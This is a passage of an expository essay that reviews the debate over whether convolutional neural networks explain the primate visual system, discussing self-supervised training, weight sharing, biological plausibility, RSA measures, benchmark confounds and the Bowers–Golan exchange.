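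Behaviour was harder to match. The 2019 network's final outputs resembled primate choices less than a supervised network's did. Adding labels for 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 images, closed much of the gap. In the 2021 tests, most of the self-supervised networks performed about as poorly on degraded images as standard supervised ones. Three did better on some kinds of degradation, but supervised networks trained on images altered in the same way did just as well.

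These results remove one of the strongest objections to CNNs as models of a developing brain. They also add to doubts about whether object recognition explains IT's properties. But contrastive learning has built-in assumptions too, because the designer's choice of how to alter the images determines which changes the network will learn to ignore.

### The same filter at every position

A CNN shares one set of weights across all positions, and the cortex has no known way of doing this. Sharing greatly reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. A 3 × 3 filter applied at 10,000 positions has 9 adjustable weights if the positions share them and 90,000 if they do not. Lindsay suggested that genes might produce the same feature detectors across the visual field, or that each region might learn them from experience, and thought some evidence favoured learning.

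In his 2021 post on xcorr, Mineault argued that the assumption that the same detectors repeat at every position is reasonable over short distances but fails over long ones. Nearby cells in the visual cortex receive input from nearby points on the retina through similar local wiring, so their detectors should be similar. But vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze and coarser further out, whereas a standard CNN has the same resolution everywhere. The scene also differs by position, because people look directly at faces, hands are usually in the lower half of the view, and the ground looks unlike the sky.

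Mineault illustrated this by fitting features from the CNN VGG-19 to brain scans of V1 and generating an image that the fitted model predicted would activate V1 strongly. The image had curved patterns near the centre and a bias towards lines radiating from it, and its level of detail varied with distance from the centre. An image made from the same features without the fit had none of these properties.

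Two replies in the post explain how similar filters could arise without copying. Blake Richards pointed out that if every part of the visual field receives images with the same statistics, each part will learn the same features without sharing weights. LeCun noted that unsupervised learning could find separate filters for each position now that data are plentiful. Weight sharing had compensated for the small datasets of 1989.

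Richards's argument depends on the statistics being the same everywhere, which Mineault denies at large scales. If both are right, learned filters should be similar in neighbouring regions and differ more with distance. The usual benchmarks test this poorly. Tiago Marques observed in the same exchange that most recordings come from cells that respond just outside the centre of gaze, a small part of the visual field. Mineault added that the scoring method allows the network's features to be recombined, which would hide the difference anyway. A high Brain-Score result is therefore little evidence that weight sharing is a harmless simplification across the whole field.

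### Inhibition, backpropagation and feedback

CNNs also break Dale's law, the rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. A CNN unit can excite some targets and inhibit others. Lindsay suggested reading a negative weight as an excitatory connection to a local inhibitory neuron, which then suppresses the target. She warned that this detail may make sense only if the model includes local circuits. Mineault doubted that obeying the law would improve a network's Brain-Score, because the benchmark's recordings did not identify cell types.

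Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could learn by backpropagation. Lindsay replies that most methods for fitting models in neuroscience do not imitate biological learning, and that backpropagation can be treated as one more way to set parameters. This works as a defence of the finished network, but it means that the network's training cannot explain how the brain learns. Researchers are still looking for alternatives, and Passi and Bonner (2025), in *Modeling visual cortex with local unsupervised learning*, still describe both backpropagation and supervised training as biologically implausible.

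Information in a standard CNN flows only forwards, while the visual cortex also has many connections within areas and from later areas back to earlier ones. Lindsay cites studies in which adding these recurrent connections improved both accuracy on difficult images and the match to later parts of the neural response. Wichmann and Geirhos object that recurrence adds no computational power, because a feedforward network with enough layers can carry out the same steps one after another. That is correct, but a hundred layers that perform the computation of one recurrent area match its anatomy poorly, which counts against them as a mechanistic model.

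Ordinary CNNs lack even some of the visual system's forward pathways. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, point to pathways that reach later visual areas without passing through V1. After damage to V1, those areas keep between 20% and 80% of their earlier activity, whereas removing an early layer from an ordinary CNN would leave the later layers with no input.

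### Other animals, images and tasks

Most of the evidence for CNNs comes from primates. Lindsay reported much weaker results for rodents, probably in part because the tasks researchers give them need less elaborate processing. Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, found that the early and middle convolutional layers could account for rodents' performance on object tasks. Nayebi and colleagues extended this idea in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, which also tested contrastive training. They describe the mouse visual cortex as a system with limited resources that learns a general-purpose representation by itself, which would make a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories the wrong model for it.

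*Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021), published after the review, used RSA to compare 14 CNNs with brain scans of people viewing real and artificial objects. Some networks fully captured the responses of early visual areas to real objects, but none fully captured those of higher areas. For artificial objects, none fully captured the responses at either level. Storrs and colleagues found that networks can have the right features in the wrong proportions, which may explain part of the shortfall in higher areas. The failure on artificial objects suggests that a good match on everyday pictures may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

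Lindsay's broadest criticism was that naming objects is a small part of what vision is for. Animals also use vision to move around, handle things and reason about a scene. Much of this involves the dorsal stream, a second chain of visual areas that deals with motion and spatial relations, but for years there were few recordings for testing models of it. The largest comparable dataset had 45 neurons until Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *STSBench*, released recordings of 2,244 neurons from two macaques. The animals watched about 4,500 first-person video clips, each a fifth of a second long.

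The team compared several CNNs whose filters extend through time as well as across the image. Networks trained directly on the recordings predicted the neurons better than a network trained to estimate the viewer's own motion, which an earlier study had proposed as the purpose of the dorsal stream. In a network trained to recognise actions, the early layers predicted the neurons better than the later ones. Convolutional networks can evidently fit these neurons, but researchers have not yet found a task for the dorsal stream like the one the 2014 studies found for IT, which produced the best available match without any neural data.

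## Whether a network that predicts the brain explains it

A CNN that predicted the activity of every neuron in the ventral stream would still consist of millions of weights that nobody can interpret. Lindsay discusses this problem in a short section headed "Are they understandable?". Some researchers think it is unavoidable because a model complex enough to do real-world tasks will not have stages that anyone can describe simply. Lindsay agrees that labels such as "tuned to orientation" or "face detector" leave out most of what a CNN computes, but she thinks more compact descriptions may exist. She adds that nearly every complaint about opaque networks applies equally to brains.

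### Describing how a network learns

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet people who understand every line cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They therefore propose describing a network compactly, by its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and its learning rule. They think neuroscientists should study brains in the same way, by asking how the brain learns to work.

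Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. They expect a system with a broad range of human abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of the information it needs comes from the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle. Researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable values, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

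Some neuroscientists hope to summarise the brain's neurons the way temperature summarises the vast number of molecules in a gas. Lillicrap and Kording reply that molecules are interchangeable, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

Lindsay is more hopeful, citing a study in which as many as 95% of a network's weights could be predicted from the other 5%, and a training method that produces equally good networks with a fraction of the connections. This is weak support, since 5% of a network the size of AlexNet is three million numbers. She makes a stronger point when she asks whether an explanation of vision must include all of ImageNet. What a network learns depends on its training images as well as its architecture, objective and learning rule, and the DINOv3 experiments showed that the choice of images affects the match to the brain. Lindsay hopes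 that researchers can replace the images with statistics that capture what matters in them.

### What a unit responds to and what it does

Since Hubel and Wiesel, neuroscientists have described visual cells mainly by their tuning, or what makes them fire. In a 2018 study with Kenneth Miller, Lindsay compared the tuning of units in a trained CNN with their gradients. A unit's gradient for a category is how much the network's evidence for that category changes when the unit becomes slightly more active.

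A unit can respond strongly to a category yet have little effect on whether the network recognises it. Suppose unit A has an activity of 10 when the network sees a cat and feeds into the "cat" score with a weight of 0.1, while unit B has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2. A is the cat detector if we judge by tuning, but raising its activity by 1 adds only 0.1 to the score, while raising B's by 1 adds 2. Lindsay and Miller found that in a real network, too, a unit's response to a category was only loosely related to its role in recognising that category.

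The study was about attention, which, according to one theory, strengthens the neurons that prefer whatever the animal is looking for. The network reproduced several known effects of attention, but its results also suggested that attention in early visual areas might work by producing the most useful activity in later areas, regardless of what the early cells prefer. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023), which Lindsay co-wrote, gives this as an example of mechanistic understanding gained from a network. This hypothesis is a better example of such understanding than a high neural predictivity score because it specifies what the early cells should do and why, and an experiment on animals could show that it is wrong.

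### Which kind of similarity matters

Bojana Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, lists Lindsay's review among several that present this modelling as a search for mechanistic explanations. She argues that the search has not succeeded, in five steps:

1. A model explains an ability mechanistically only if its parts, and the dependencies between them, map onto parts of the brain and the causal relations between those. The model may leave out detail, as the scheme "DNA to RNA to protein" does.
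2. In object recognition, the parts that matter most are representations, the patterns of activity that later stages use to tell objects apart.
3. Much of the evidence for a mapping comes from RSA, which needs a measure of how different two patterns are.
4. The available measures disagree about which property of the activity carries the information. Correlation ignores the overall strength of a response, and Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two patterns, includes it.
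5. A mapping explains recognition only if it uses the property that recognition depends on, and the researchers who use RSA have not established which property that is.

Three invented patterns of activity across three units show how far the measures can diverge:

| Patterns compared | 1 − correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) | 0 | 3.74 |
| (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 2.83 |

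The vector (1, 2, 3) is identical to (2, 4, 6) and as different as possible from (3, 2, 1) when measured by correlation, but it is closer to (3, 2, 1) in Euclidean distance.

Grujičić's real example is a 2014 brain-scan study of a face-selective area, in which people saw faces turned to five angles. The researchers wanted to know whether each cell prefers a single view or responds alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees left and right. The single-view hypothesis fitted the data better with correlation, but both hypotheses fitted equally well with Euclidean distance.

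Grujičić also denies that CNNs show how recognition could *possibly* work. A model can show how something could possibly work without much evidence behind it, if it narrows the search for an explanation. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing narrowed the search by showing that segregation can arise merely because people prefer not to be in a minority. Grujičić thinks a CNN doesn't do this, because the same network supports one account of the brain's code when similarity is measured by correlation and a contradictory one when it is measured by Euclidean distance.

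The first half of Grujičić's argument is stronger than the second. A researcher can test whether response strength matters in one layer of a network by doubling the layer's activity and seeing whether the network's answers change. The uncertainty is about the brain and about comparing the network with it. Grujičić also sets aside experiments that intervene on neurons, including Bashivan and colleagues' test with images designed using a CNN. Her argument therefore shows that RSA scores cannot establish a shared mechanism, which is a weaker claim than the one in her title. She also suggests a useful check. If a measure captures what matters for recognition, networks that it rates as similar should also make similar mistakes.

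Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who led the 2014 study of monkey V4 and IT, make the opposing case in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They revise the mapping requirement in Grujičić's first step and call their version 3M++. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), the original requirement seemed to demand a fairly direct match between the parts of a model and the parts of a brain. Cao and Yamins allow abstraction as long as the model keeps the causally relevant features needed to produce the phenomenon. A model of object recognition must therefore recognise objects, but it need not contain synapses or spikes. They hold that CNNs already meet this standard for the ventral stream.

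Grujičić also accepts abstract models, so the dispute is about the evidence for the mapping between network and brain. Cao and Yamins compare this mapping to one between two animals' brains, which suggests rejecting any measure that implies two healthy monkeys have different mechanisms. However, correlation and Euclidean distance might both pass this test, and neuroscientists would still not know which property the rest of the brain uses.

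### Good predictions from the wrong features

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) raise an objection that applies to regression as well as RSA. They dispute the common claim that deep neural networks (DNNs) are the best models of human vision, and quote versions of it from Storrs and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues, among others.

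A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways. Bowers and colleagues think a model can likewise score well on brain benchmarks without working like the brain, because the images differ in shape, texture, colour and size at once and the model gets one score for the whole set. In ordinary photographs, things with similar shapes usually have similar textures, so a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. To separate the effects of shape and texture, researchers have to manipulate the images, as in the test with a cat in an elephant's skin. Brain-Score includes some experiments that manipulated images, but it averages over their conditions, which hides the effect of each manipulation.

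Members of Bowers's group tested this worry by training networks on photographs with small added patches of pixels whose position indicated the category. The networks learned to use the patches. When the distances between patch positions mirrored the distances between categories in monkey IT, the networks matched IT by RSA about as well as networks trained normally on photographs. In further work, unpublished at the time, networks trained on patches also predicted IT much better by regression when the test images contained patches.

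The experimenters engineered this match by using the IT data to decide where to put the patches. It proves that a high score is possible without shared features, but doesn't show how ordinary networks get their scores. However, texture and shape are already linked in the photographs that researchers normally use, without anyone engineering the link. The best evidence against coincidence is again the experiment by Bashivan and colleagues, whose test images were not ordinary photographs.

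The group also has practical complaints. When they wrote, Brain-Score's IT results were based on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Models' scores on its two V1 benchmarks correlated at only 0.42. One version of MobileNet ranked in the top 10 on one benchmark and outside the top 110 on the other.

### Networks as a language for hypotheses

The journal published the article with 29 commentaries. Golan, Taylor and 13 colleagues, including Lindsay and Kording, wrote one of them, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*. They agree that current networks fail to explain many findings from psychology, and cite Lindsay's review as one of several discussions of such shortcomings. But they say that each failure counts against a particular model. They argue that no experiment could refute networks in general, because a suitable neural network can approximate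 any dynamical system, and that networks are better treated as a language for stating hypotheses that experiments can refute.

Golan and colleagues also defend the phrase "current best". Networks are image-computable, meaning that they produce a prediction for any image, so researchers have endless opportunities to prove them wrong. They are also the only models that recognise objects about as well as people do, and they predict people's errors and neural responses better than the alternatives, though far from perfectly. Golan and colleagues see benchmarks and controlled experiments as two ends of a range, and want models that succeed across all of it.

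The point about language is right, but it does not support the claim about "current best". If networks can express any mechanism, then neural networks as a class explain nothing in particular, and only a specific trained network can be a good or bad model of vision. The point also departs from Lindsay's review, in which she argued that parts of a particular family of networks correspond to parts of the visual system.

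Doerig and colleagues develop the idea using the philosophy of Imre Lakatos. For Lakatos, a research programme has a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they do test. For example, when planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. A programme deserves support as long as its core keeps producing new predictions that prove correct. In Doerig and colleagues' version, the core is the view that networks are the right language for theories of the brain, and the belt consists of individual models.

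On this view, repairing texture bias with new training images does not by itself show progress, because the repair was designed to fix a known failure. The prediction about attention would count as progress if experiments confirmed it. Doerig and colleagues also write that fitting data "is not enough for true understanding", and that the variance a single network explains is not very informative, since even random networks explain some. They prefer to compare networks that differ in one respect, such as whether they have recurrent connections. They exclude from their programme work that fits an engineer's network to brain data without a biological hypothesis, which includes much of the benchmark work.

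### The critics' rejoinder

Bowers and colleagues published a response alongside the commentaries. They denied having urged anyone to abandon DNNs, and their target article supports this, since it advises people who build networks to concentrate on explaining the results of psychological experiments. In their view, Golan and colleagues were defending networks against a criticism nobody had made.

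The critics also argued that a model should be judged by the findings it explains, and that image-computability, the ability to process photographs, is a bonus rather than a requirement. A 1992 model called JIM recognises only simple line drawings and cannot be given a Brain-Score, but it accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together, which current DNNs do not.

They doubted that there is a range between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because a study either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or it does not. They pointed out that texture bias and adversarial images, the two discoveries that Golan and colleagues credit with driving progress, both came from controlled experiments.

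Another commentary offered a causal test as an answer. Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a transformed version of the brain's response to the same picture, and the network still recognised objects more often than chance. The critics replied that accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to below 2% in another. They added that the transformation might have turned the brain's shape signals into texture signals the network could use.

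Both sides accept that current networks miss many psychological findings, that controlled experiments are valuable, and that researchers should keep building networks with new tasks, training images and architectures. They disagree about whether a high benchmark score is evidence that a network and the brain share a mechanism, and whether today's networks should be called the best models.

The critics have the better argument on benchmarks, because Golan and colleagues acknowledge that such studies can be inconclusive but do not say how to rule out a confound. The dispute over the "best" model is harder to settle, because JIM cannot predict the response to a photograph and a standard CNN does not represent how parts are arranged. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* recommends that people in this debate first define "explanation", then specify which aspect of the model explains which aspect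 of the visual system. Lillicrap and Kording would point to the model's learning procedure and Grujičić to its representations, and a network could succeed by one of these standards but fail by the other.

### Testing the methods

Lindsay ended her discussion of understanding by suggesting that CNNs are a good place to work out what understanding a neural system would look like. She has since made this a separate project. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard methods of analysis reveal how a circuit computes. They can observe and alter everything in an artificial network, so they can check a method's results against what the network does. Her work with Miller had already tested tuning this way, and the outcome was discouraging.

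Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau returned to the argument in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. She has also proposed a more concrete goal for such methods, to explain how a given change in a circuit produces a given change in behaviour. AI researchers who try to interpret their own systems have much the same goal. According to The Transmitter, Lindsay told a workshop that the fields involved could merge into one, "neural systems understanding", and that neuroscience would probably gain the most.

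Using CNNs to test methods for studying the brain does not require them to resemble the brain very closely. If a method cannot explain how a network works when every part of it is visible, it is unlikely to do better on a brain, where researchers can record only a small fraction of the cells. Success on a network would be less informative, because a brain might be organised in a way that makes the method fail.

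Other researchers have tried to improve how models are compared with the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether good neural predictions validate one architecture over another. CNNs and transformers score similarly, which suggests that good predictions often do not. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model must match both behaviour and internal representations as closely as the biological measurements allow. No network discussed so far comes close to meeting this standard for monkey IT.

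The test would rule out a model that gives the same answers as humans but reaches them differently, provided that the difference shows up in the measurements. It would not remove the confound that Bowers and colleagues describe, because a network that relied on texture could still pass if shape and texture went together in every test image. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, see the same gap in the large pretrained models neuroscientists now use, which predict brain data well. They think the main task is to link the computations inside these models to the mechanisms that produce neural activity and thought.
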